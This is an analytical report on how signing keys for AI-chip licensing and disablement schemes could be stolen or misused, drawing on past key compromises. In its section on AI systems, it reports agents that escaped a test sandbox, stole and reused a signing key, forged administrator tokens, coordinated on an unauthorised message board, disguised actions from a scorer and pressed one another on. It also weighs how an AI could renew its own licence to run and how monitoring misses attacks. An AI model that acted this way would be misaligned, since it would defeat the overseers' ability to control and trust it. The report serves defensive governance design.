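Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider having each of two rival blocs build the security parts for the other's chips, so that neither can get round its own restrictions. They think this could work for the tamper-resistant casing but probably not for the processor that checks licences, because one bloc could plant flaws in it and use them to restrict the other's chips. They also consider putting two processors in every chip, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This would prevent either bloc from removing a chip's restrictions by itself, but a bloc could still disable chips by building a processor that gives a wrong output on command.

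The Chinese government has already raised the possibility of a hidden off-switch. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator met with Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator's statement, quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The quoted passage offers no technical evidence. Nvidia has firmly denied the accusation, according to a TRT World article on the company's plans for location-checking software. A licensing scheme would make the Chinese complaint partly true, because the chips would contain a mechanism that allowed a foreign body to stop them.

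A government that bought its chips lawfully could still have a reason to steal the licensing key if it feared being cut off. With a copy, it could license its own chips if the authoriser refused. It would not need to use the copy before then, so the authoriser might have nothing to detect.

### Using a stolen key or holding it

A thief may lose a stolen key by using it, because the use may expose the theft, or by waiting, because the owner may replace the key for other reasons. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically for any secret means of getting into a rival's computers. The model depends on two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the means will still work next year if its holder uses it now, and persistence, *P*, is the same chance if the holder waits.

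The model also includes the stakes, *s*, which are what the holder would gain by acting this year. They change from year to year, and the holder cannot predict them. A discount factor, *w*, reflects a preference for gains now over gains later, and *V* is the value of having a working key. Using the key this year is worth *s* + *wSV*, the immediate gain plus the value of a key that may survive. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore use the key when

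*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

For a disablement key, *S* is close to zero, because an outage would soon lead the authoriser to replace the key. A thief could in effect use it only once. If *P* is high, the right-hand side is large and the holder should save the key for a major event.

With a licensing key, *S* may be almost as high as *P*, since running hidden chips does little to expose the theft. The right-hand side is then close to zero, so the thief should start at once and continue for as long as possible. If each year of forged licences is worth the same amount, *w* is 0.9, and the key has a 90% chance of surviving each year of use, the key is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3 years of licences. If the chance of survival is 50%, it is worth only about 1.8 years. A state would therefore have good reason to limit the licences to a few secure sites and avoid boasting about what it trained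 there.

A state might also use a disablement key for covert sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, made some of them speed up in short bursts and kept the control panel from showing the change. Axelrod and Iliev note that it escaped detection for 17 months. Someone with a disablement key could similarly slow a few chips at a time, so that a rival's engineers blamed faulty hardware for their failed training runs. This would work only if the chips did not record the commands they received, or if nobody read the records.

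A stolen secret may keep working for some time after its owner discovers the theft. RSA, an American security company, supplied SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing passcode for logging in to a network. Each token computes its passcodes from a secret number, called a seed, which the customer's server also has. On 17 March 2011 RSA disclosed that intruders had stolen data about the system. On 21 May attackers tried to enter the network of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They may have combined stolen seeds with log-in details obtained through deceptive emails, according to Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* (2011). The seeds, like the SIM keys, were shared secrets and not signing keys.

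In 2011, attackers used data stolen from the security company RSA against one of its customers, Lockheed Martin, which says it stopped the attack. RSA confirmed the link on 2 June, and its chairman said the thieves had wanted defence secrets, not money, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Route Fifty's *Another major defense contractor hacked; RSA tokens likely involved* (2011) reports that a second contractor, L-3 Communications, was also a suspected target. The thieves stole from a supplier to reach its customers, and a state might steal an authoriser's keys for the same reason.

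The seeds stolen from RSA remained useful until customers replaced their physical tokens. About 40 million people used the tokens, and Lockheed Martin told all 133,000 of its employees to reset their passwords, according to Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin Suffers Massive Cyberattack* (2011). Lockheed was still replacing 45,000 tokens in June. RSA's customers wanted the replacements, but the holders of diverted chips would refuse a new key.

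The model's weakness is that nobody can measure *S* and *P* with much confidence for a key that no one has yet stolen, so the direction of its result is more dependable than any number it produces. Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because, they argue, it has fewer quantities that are hard to measure.

### How a crisis could lead to an early strike

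Suppose a state has secretly stolen the key that disables its rival's chips and is saving it for a war. Relations worsen, and the rival announces a firmware update that will replace the key its chips accept. The rival may have detected the theft or may just be doing routine maintenance. The thief cannot tell which, but knows the stolen key will soon be useless.

Axelrod and Iliev model the stakes as rolls of a die whose six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so a few events matter far more than the rest. The table applies their formula to those stakes. The probabilities are illustrative. *w* is 0.9, and *S* is zero because the first use exposes the theft.

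| Chance that an unused key still works next year | Lowest stakes at which the thief should strike | Chance of a strike in the first year | Value of the key to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 1 in 3 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 1 in 2 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 in 6 | 10.7 |

A thief who expects to keep the key can justify using it only in the two gravest kinds of event, but almost any event would justify using it if the thief expected to lose it. A state that would have waited for a war might strike during a tariff dispute. The rival's attempt to protect itself would then have brought on the attack, much as a country that fears losing its missiles to a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

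The rival still has reason to replace the old key. Doing so makes that key less valuable to the thief, which reduces the expected total harm if the thief's gains roughly equal the rival's losses. But announcing an unscheduled replacement during a crisis, then installing it gradually over weeks, gives the thief a reason to strike and time to do it. Replacing the key on a fixed schedule would at least not look like a response to the crisis.

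A state that was forging licences with a stolen licensing key could be more cautious about using a stolen disablement key. If it had stolen both keys from the same authoriser, using the disablement key would set off an investigation that might uncover the other theft. Diverted chips might keep running on the old licensing key, but chips made afterwards would require a new one. The state would have to weigh that loss against the gain from a strike. Its agencies might disagree, with the generals wanting to stop the rival's data centres and the officials running its secret computing programme wanting to leave them alone.

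A government can also act out of pride. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in haste after Stuxnet came to light, to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but the cleanup took only four days. Leaders who wanted to retaliate visibly might use a disablement key even if the outage would be short.

The state that controls the authoriser could also act first. If it expected a conflict, it might refuse new licences to the other side's lawful chips, which would stop working within days. The other side, knowing this, might use a stolen disablement key before its own chips stopped. Each government would then have a reason to act before the other, even if both would have preferred to wait.

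### Recruiting insiders

The Intercept observes that GCHQ and the NSA could have bribed, blackmailed or coerced someone at a SIM card company, but that this would have carried a substantial risk of exposure. Remote hacking was safer. A well-run authoriser would keep its most important keys on machines that outsiders cannot reach over a network, which would make its employees more attractive targets.

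The GCHQ documents show how an agency might choose whom to target. Analysts scored more than 150 email addresses by how often their users mentioned certain technical terms, then searched the highest-scoring accounts more intensively. They picked out one Gemalto employee in Thailand because he sent encrypted files, which suggested that he might handle valuable material, and noted that he would be "a good place to start". At an authoriser, the equivalent people would include the engineers who maintain the signing machines and the staff who look after the backups, as well as the official custodians of the keys.

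An insider who approves applications could add a front company to the list of permitted owners instead of copying a key, and the authoriser would then issue the company real licences. This is easier than stealing a key and needs no technical skill, but it leaves a record of who approved the company, and the authoriser can stop renewing the licences once it discovers the fraud. A copied key can be used to forge licences without leaving such a record, and it still works after the authoriser dismisses the employee who copied it.

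A state could afford a large bribe. Even $10 million is about 4% of the $237 million at which the earlier example valued the work of 20,000 diverted chips. Intelligence services also use friendship, ideology and threats to relatives to persuade people. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry into allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted the company's chief executive. China rejects the allegations, which do not concern signing keys, and the article reports that the board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets.

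### Criminals: extortion and the sale of licences

Criminals have less reason than states to wait. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the stakes are much the same every year for a thief who profits from stolen credit cards, so the best policy is to start at once and continue for as long as possible. A criminal with a disablement key would probably try to make money from it before the authoriser replaced it.

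A criminal group would most obviously use the keys for extortion, which the chip industry already knows from the 2022 breach of Nvidia. The criminals would stop a few hundred chips as a demonstration and demand payment to leave the rest alone. A data-centre owner losing millions of dollars a day might want to pay. But the demonstration would prove that the key was stolen, and the authoriser would begin to replace it. The owner might do better to disconnect the chips from any source of stop orders for a few days. Paying would not make the owner safe for long, because the criminals could not prove that no copy of the key remained.

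If nobody can replace the key, as when the matching public key is hardwired into the chip, the threat would last for the life of the chips. The criminal could demand payment every year or sell the key to someone else. But victims would have little reason to pay the first demand if they expected a second, so even with a permanent threat, the criminal might earn less than the damage they could cause.

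If chips ran on licences that expire, extortionists could also lock the authoriser out of its own licensing key. Ransomware gangs already encrypt companies' files and charge to decrypt them. If a gang did this to every working copy of a licensing key, the authoriser would have until the current licences expired to pay, and would face pressure from every chip owner at once. A sound backup would defeat the scheme if the gang had not reached it too and the authoriser could restore it in time.

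Selling forged licences to smugglers would attract less attention and might pay better. Customers appear to exist already. American prosecutors have accused smuggling rings linked to China of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors into China, according to TRT World. Computing on one chip for 180 days is worth about $11,800, and the seller could charge a fraction of that per chip twice a year.

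A criminal would do better to sell licences than the key itself, because a customer who had the key would no longer need the seller and could undercut the seller's prices. Petrie's 2024 firmware design would make this easy, because the seller could hand over a batch of licences on a memory stick. His 2025 design uses nonces, so the seller would have to run a continuing service, probably online. Investigators could trace that service or pose as customers.

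Each new customer for forged licences could expose the seller. If each had, for illustration, a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, a seller with one customer would have a 95% chance of avoiding exposure that year, but a seller with 20 would have only a 36% chance. Selling widely would therefore lead to earlier exposure, and the seller might earn more from a single rich customer who valued secrecy. The most likely customer of this kind is a state that cannot buy chips legally, which could get forged licences from the seller without stealing the keys itself.

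## Could an AI system obtain the keys?

Licensing and disablement keys for AI chips do not exist yet, so no AI system can have stolen one. In July 2026, however, AI agents built by OpenAI stole a closely related kind of signing key from the company. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

Unlike a state or criminal, an AI system could have a reason to seek governance keys because they may control the chips it runs on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* lists CNAS's operating licences among the possible ways to stop an AI system that has escaped human control, since refusing licences would cut off its computing. A system with the licensing key could renew its own permission to run. If it already controlled the software that loads licences, it could install the forged ones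 without needing a smuggler to deliver them.

A disablement key would protect an AI system less than a licensing key would. The authoriser could still send a genuine stop order, so the AI system would have to block the orders or destroy every copy of the key. It could still use the key to disable other people's chips, including those that run the software monitoring it. Defenders already depend on such software. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the main victim of the July intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack.

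The keys would not protect an AI system from someone who cuts the power, so they would matter most if the system had copied itself to machines whose operators could not or would not switch them off. Such a system might also move to older chips that have no licence check. Finding these might be easier than stealing a key for years, until licensed chips became widespread.

The chipmaker or agency that issues licences may also already use AI agents to write code, process applications or maintain servers. Such an agent could obtain signatures by breaking into the issuing service, misusing the access it already has, or persuading the people who approve them.

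### Breaking into the issuing service

The July theft happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through that service and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test.

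On 13 July the agents also copied the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens, which are short messages that prove a user's identity and permissions. They forged an administrator's token and used it half an hour later to list the service's users and permissions. This was a private signing key, unlike the SIM keys that GCHQ collected and the seeds taken from RSA. Artifactory accepted the forged token because it was signed with the real key, and a chip would accept a forged licence for the same reason.

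The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, six days after the theft. That same day, in a separate test, agents using a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to forge a new administrator token. Shutting down the agents that steal a key may therefore not end the compromise, because other agents can find a copy the first ones left behind.

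An earlier episode may be more worrying for an authoriser, because better protection of the key would not have prevented it. On 26 June, agents became administrators of Artifactory without stealing its key. A flaw made the service issue a validly signed token in response to a request it should have refused. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents found another way onto the internet within two days of its return.

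Most of this account comes from OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) checked part of it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

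The investigators confirm that agents had administrator access to Artifactory towards the end of the period they studied, which closed on 13 July. Their remit did not cover later events, so OpenAI is the only source for the reuse of the key on 19 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

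Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Stealing a key to avoid being shut down would be very different, but an agent that breaks rules to finish a task might also break them if an expiring licence were about to interrupt it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well AI models can carry out an intrusion from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

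AISI had told the models to attack and given them access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. An authoriser should be much better defended than this network, though Hugging Face and OpenAI both had security teams and still lost credentials.

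Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, an authoriser would have to worry about two companies' models instead of one.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence about better-protected software. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened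 operating system, starting from an ordinary user's permissions.

A signing server would also run on an operating system, so these results matter to an authoriser. But the classification is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and finding software flaws is only part of breaking into an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

AISI, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues do not report any tests against a licence-signing service or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. OpenAI does not mention an HSM in its account of the July theft, and software running on the Artifactory server could read the key. The theft is therefore strong evidence that agents can take a poorly protected signing key, but it provides little evidence about whether they could take a well-protected one.

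### Misusing access granted for ordinary work

An agent working for an authoriser might not have to break in. OpenAI had given its agents a shared Artifactory credential so they could install software. The agents used it to build a message board without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it as the starting point for becoming administrators.

An AI agent that processed licence applications could approve a front company, as a bribed employee might. An agent that wrote code could weaken the rules that decide which chips qualify. An agent at a chipmaker could leave a flaw in the firmware's licence check, and the company itself would then sign the flawed firmware. Petrie's warning about employees who insert back doors applies equally to AI agents that do an employee's work.

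Using one agent to check another's work may not help much if both are copies of the same model, because they may share faults. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% soon joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A few others refused, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

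These agents lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI says its production instructions and the software around the model can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July intrusion, tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

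Astra's result is encouraging, but even a rare fault matters when agents do a lot of work. For example, if agents tried to exceed their permissions in one of every 1,000 tasks, an authoriser whose agents performed 10,000 tasks a day would face about ten attempts a day.

Monitoring would catch some attempts by an AI system to obtain the keys. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 purpose-built simulated attacks in ten trials. Twenty of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight in all ten. An agent's own records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised one action as another. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators, but the same trick could mislead someone checking which licences an agent had requested.

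### Persuading the people who approve signatures

An AI system could also try to persuade a custodian to approve a signature. The July incident provides almost no evidence on whether this would work on a person. OpenAI describes one agent that proposed sending a polite email to ask a dataset's owner for access, but raised an ethical concern about doing so. Another agent told it not to send the email without explicit consent. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report testing whether an AI system can persuade a key custodian.

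The agents persuaded one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. When agents had little time left, others acted as recruiters and pressed them to sacrifice their own test scores for experiments that might help the group.

A person can also approve the wrong request, especially if a compromised screen shows something other than what the machine will sign. Replacing that person with an AI agent could increase the risk, since at least one such agent has followed a stranger's instructions.

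### What an offline device can prevent

A root key that never leaves an offline device is well protected against an AI system that can act only through computers. Someone has to carry each request to the device and bring the signature back, and that person can refuse. Better hacking skills alone would not give an AI system physical access to the device, so it would have to deceive, pay or threaten people, as an intelligence agency might. The remaining digital risk comes from what people bring to the device, such as a software update that an AI agent has written.

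A licence service that runs continuously cannot work this way. The service in Petrie's 2025 design would produce about 23,000 signatures a second in response to outside requests, according to his illustrative figures. An HSM could keep the issuing key from leaving the building, but it would still sign the requests the licensing software sent. An AI system that controlled the software could get licences without copying the key, much as the agents obtained a signed token from Artifactory in June.

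Under Petrie's 2024 firmware design, an AI system might need to control licence signing only briefly. At a thousand signatures a second, it could sign half a year's licences for 20,000 chips in eight minutes. By comparison, OpenAI took six days to raise the alarm about its agents. Petrie's 2025 design would require the AI system to keep its access, giving defenders longer to find it.

Longer licences would let the authoriser do more of the signing offline. If a million chips each needed one firmware-style licence every 90 days, the authoriser would sign about 11,000 a day, few enough for staff to carry in batches to an offline machine. But an AI system that had just received a genuine licence could keep running for three months after the authoriser decided to stop it.

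### Keeping AI agents away from the signing system

An authoriser should not let AI agents request signatures, change the rules for granting licences or administer the machines used for either. Agents could sort applications and recommend decisions if a person makes the final decision from records the agents cannot alter. People should review any code that agents write for the licensing service or the chips' firmware before anyone signs it. Each agent should have its own limited credentials, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without disrupting the others. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had become administrators of Artifactory and then stopped giving new research tasks the shared credential.

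OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit an authoriser whose licences lasted for days, because chips would keep running while staff investigated. Data centre operators should also be able to cut the power without using the signing system, in case an AI system has taken control of it.

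An authoriser that kept agents out of its signing system would lose some useful help. Hugging Face used AI to investigate the July intrusion, and OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly to find weaknesses. The authoriser could get much the same benefit by giving agents copies of its logs and a separate replica of the signing service with dummy keys. It could then let them attack an HSM while human defenders were on duty, and count any unauthorised signature as a success for the agents, even if the key never left the device.

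## How have comparable keys been lost before?

In the six cases below, which date from 2011 to 2025, companies lost control of signing keys that served much the same function as a governance key would. The keys determined which websites a browser would trust, who could read an email account, and what low-level software a computer would load.

Control of comparable keys has failed in four ways. Intruders made a signing service sign false documents without copying its key. Thieves copied keys outright. Manufacturers left test keys in products they sold. A badly designed check let outsiders forge approval without stealing anything. The difference matters to an authoriser because a defence against one kind of loss may not stop another. OpenAI's agents did the first two in the summer of 2026, when they misused Artifactory's signing service and later copied its key.

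### A signing service misused: DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signed certificates stating which public key belonged to which website. Browsers worldwide accepted its signature, so anyone who could sign as DigiNotar could pose as a site such as Google.

*Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation for DigiNotar and the Dutch government, dates the intrusion to 17 June 2011. The intruder got in through public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. The signing servers were in a separate part of the network with no direct route from the internet, so the intruder went through other compromised machines and reached them on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, after eight days of experiments. Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates, in names including Google, Skype and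 the CIA.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder could use them without taking them out. Once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, the module signed whatever the connected servers sent it, and the intruder controlled all eight servers that ran certificate authorities. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign automatically generated lists of cancelled certificates. Fox-IT could rule out misuse only for the authority that served retail card payments, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

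DigiNotar discovered the false certificates itself on 19 July, nine days after the first one. An automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records had broken down, and when it resumed that day it found certificates that matched no record. Staff revoked the ones they could find and believed they had contained the problem, but the logs show another 124 false certificates on 20 July.

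Nobody could compile a complete list. The servers stored their own logs, which the intruder had tampered with. The HSM erased its logs whenever it was switched off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store them on a separate machine.

One of the certificates that DigiNotar missed was valid for every web address ending in google.com. In August an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August, 40 days after the test had raised the alarm, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that his Chrome browser had displayed. The false certificate had failed an extra check that Chrome made on Google's certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

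DigiNotar could not cancel all the false certificates individually because nobody knew all their serial numbers. On 1 September it changed its online checking service to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. The service could still have approved a false certificate if the intruder had given it the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. From 3 September the Dutch government and most browser makers that had not already done so stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, and cancelling most of its remaining certificates took until November.

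Websites could buy new certificates from DigiNotar's competitors. The owner of a chip with a single hardwired licensing key would have no such alternative.

### Keys that thieves copied: Nvidia, MSI and Microsoft

In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. It claimed to have had access for a week and to have taken at least a terabyte of data, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. Its main public demand concerned a limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency miners from hoarding graphics cards during a shortage. The limiter slowed RTX 30-series cards when it detected that they were mining Ethereum. In a message reproduced by the security company Sophos, the group told Nvidia to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that removed the limiter, or it would publish a large folder of hardware files.

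This is the closest precedent for an attack on a licensing scheme, because the attackers wanted to remove a limit on what owners could do with chips they had bought. A licence requirement would restrict owners much more, and removing it would be worth far more. But the group also threatened to sell the data, so it may have wanted money as much as it wanted the limit removed.

The demand suggests that Lapsus$ could not sign firmware for the cards, or it would have had less need of Nvidia's help. It had taken other signing keys, though. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the first 20 gigabytes Lapsus$ published included two certificates Nvidia used to sign software. Windows relies on such signatures when deciding whether to load a driver, the software that connects a device to the operating system.

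By 5 March researchers had found malicious programs signed with the stolen certificates, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them, according to Threatpost. Nvidia could not fix this alone, because the fix required changing what Windows accepted. An expiry date on an authoriser's issuing key would likewise give no protection if the chips did not enforce it, and a chip that is kept offline may have no trustworthy clock for checking the date.

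A year later the ransomware gang Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and circuit boards. The gang allegedly asked for $4 million. MSI refused, claiming that the stolen files posed no real threat to its business, according to TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*. The gang then published the files, which contained private keys. The security company Binarly had identified the keys by 5 May 2023, a month or two after the attack.

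By Binarly's count, reported in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), the gang had published 27 firmware-signing keys, which affected 57 MSI products, and four Intel Boot Guard keys, which affected 116. The count also includes an Intel key that affected 14 devices from several manufacturers. Binarly (2023) thought this key might be left over from pre-production work.

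The Boot Guard keys are most like a hardwired licensing key. Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before the computer runs it. The manufacturer permanently burns a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved key information, into the hardware. A thief with the matching private key can sign firmware that the check will accept, and the manufacturer has no easy way to change the fingerprint. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* quoted experts who feared long-lasting effects. Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding newly released firmware that depended on leaked Boot Guard keys.

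Some of those keys leaked without a known break-in. In October 2022 someone posted six gigabytes of firmware files publicly on GitHub, including five Boot Guard keys. These keys and one for another Intel component affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Matrosov and Pagani could not tell whether the leak was an accident or an attack. In early 2025 Binarly learned that a firmware update for Clevo computers contained two more keys, which anyone who downloaded the update could extract. Binarly then found the same keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices, so Clevo's carelessness had also exposed Gigabyte's customers.

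The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key is the best documented of the three, although nobody has established how it happened. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which American investigators link to the Chinese state, used the key to forge login tokens for Microsoft's email service. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

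The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert told staff that an old key was still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the email service's checks meant that the service also accepted it for company and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the intruders access to almost any account on the service.

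The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest access that Microsoft has identified. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier. The department had paid for more detailed logs than most customers received, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The Commerce Department had no such logs and learned from Microsoft on 23 June that the group had been in its mail since 6 June.

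Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. It realised on 26 June that someone was forging tokens, although the Board's report also dates the cancellation of the stolen key to 24 June, so the order of events is unclear. By 3 July Microsoft had cancelled the key, cleared the stored credentials derived from it, fixed the flaw and replaced its other token-signing keys. Microsoft no longer signed anything with the cancelled key, so every later attempt to use it came from the thieves and helped show which accounts they wanted.

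Microsoft's repairs took only about ten days because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. MSI's compromised checks were inside machines that its customers owned, as the checks on AI chips would be.

Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer able to derive private keys from public ones. In September 2023 it announced that the thieves had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It later told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. The Board considers the loss of a key much more serious when the method is unknown, because the owner cannot tell whether the thief can still get in. An authoriser in that position would not know whether a new key was safe on the same machines.

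The group had also broken into Microsoft's network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. If it took the key then, it held the key for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. Investigators have also linked the group to the 2011 theft from RSA, which suggests a lasting interest in stealing authentication secrets.

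### Test keys left in products: PKfail

Engineers need keys to test a product before it goes on sale, and they usually guard them less carefully than the keys used in the finished product. In 2024 Binarly announced that many computers on the market still trusted a test key, a problem it named PKfail.

Secure Boot, a feature that checks the software a computer loads as it starts, has a master key called the Platform Key. This key controls changes to the lists of approved and forbidden software, so a thief who has it can add malicious software to the approved list. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware for manufacturers to adapt, included a test Platform Key in its sample code and expected each manufacturer to replace it with its own. The test key's certificates carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", but several manufacturers shipped them anyway.

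Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware files and found untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of them. It identified 22 such keys in almost 900 device models, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Someone, apparently an employee of a firm that developed firmware for several brands, had published the private half of one key on GitHub, protected only by a four-character password.

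TechSpot dates that leak to 2022. An article quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* says Binarly discovered it in January 2023, but Binarly's own announcement says 2024. The summary of Matrosov and Pagani's conference talk in SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay* describes the underlying practice, shipping test keys, as a problem known since 2016 that the industry had forgotten.

The manufacturer of an affected computer must issue firmware with a new Platform Key, and the owner must install it. The share of affected firmware fell sharply after Binarly's announcement, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices released that year. Their figures cover the firmware that manufacturers release, so they do not measure how many owners of older machines have installed a repair.

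Binarly found a similar test key on some Supermicro servers, in the component that administrators use to control a server remotely. Supermicro rejected the complaint, arguing that nobody had leaked the private key and that it guarded the key as strictly as a production key. Matrosov and Pagani accept the first point but doubt the second, partly because the production certificates appear to come from a hardware security module. The test key was still in Supermicro's latest firmware when they checked again.

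Makers of licensed AI chips would need a test key to issue test licences. If a chip went into production with that key hardwired, any engineer who had kept a copy of the key could license the chip.

### Forging approval without the key: EntrySign

In the EntrySign case, Google researchers found that they could make AMD processors accept unauthorised microcode even though AMD's private signing key had not leaked. Microcode is the set of built-in instructions that determine how a processor carries out each operation, so an attacker could use this flaw to change the processor's basic behaviour. The attacker would need administrator's rights on the computer, which the owner of a diverted AI chip would already have.

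The fault was in how the processors checked signatures. Signing a short digest of a message, like the number *z* in ECDSA, is safe only if nobody can construct a second message with the same digest. AMD computed its digests with AES-CMAC, according to a post to the security mailing list oss-security (2025) and TechSpot. CMAC is meant to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that their messages are genuine, and it gives no protection against someone who knows that key.

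The reason is that such a person can run the calculation backwards. CMAC divides a message into blocks *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and computes *c*ᵢ = *E*(*m*ᵢ ⊕ *c*ᵢ₋₁) for each in turn. Here *E* is encryption with the shared key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and *c*₀ is zero. The final *c* is the digest. (The function also mixes a constant into the last block, but anyone with the key can compute it.)

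A forger writes new microcode and leaves one block, *m*ⱼ, empty. The forger calculates *c*ⱼ₋₁ by working forwards from the start and *c*ⱼ by working backwards from the desired digest, then fills the gap with *m*ⱼ = *D*(*c*ⱼ) ⊕ *c*ⱼ₋₁, where *D* is decryption. The new microcode has the same digest as the old, so AMD's signature on the old digest would also be valid for the new microcode.

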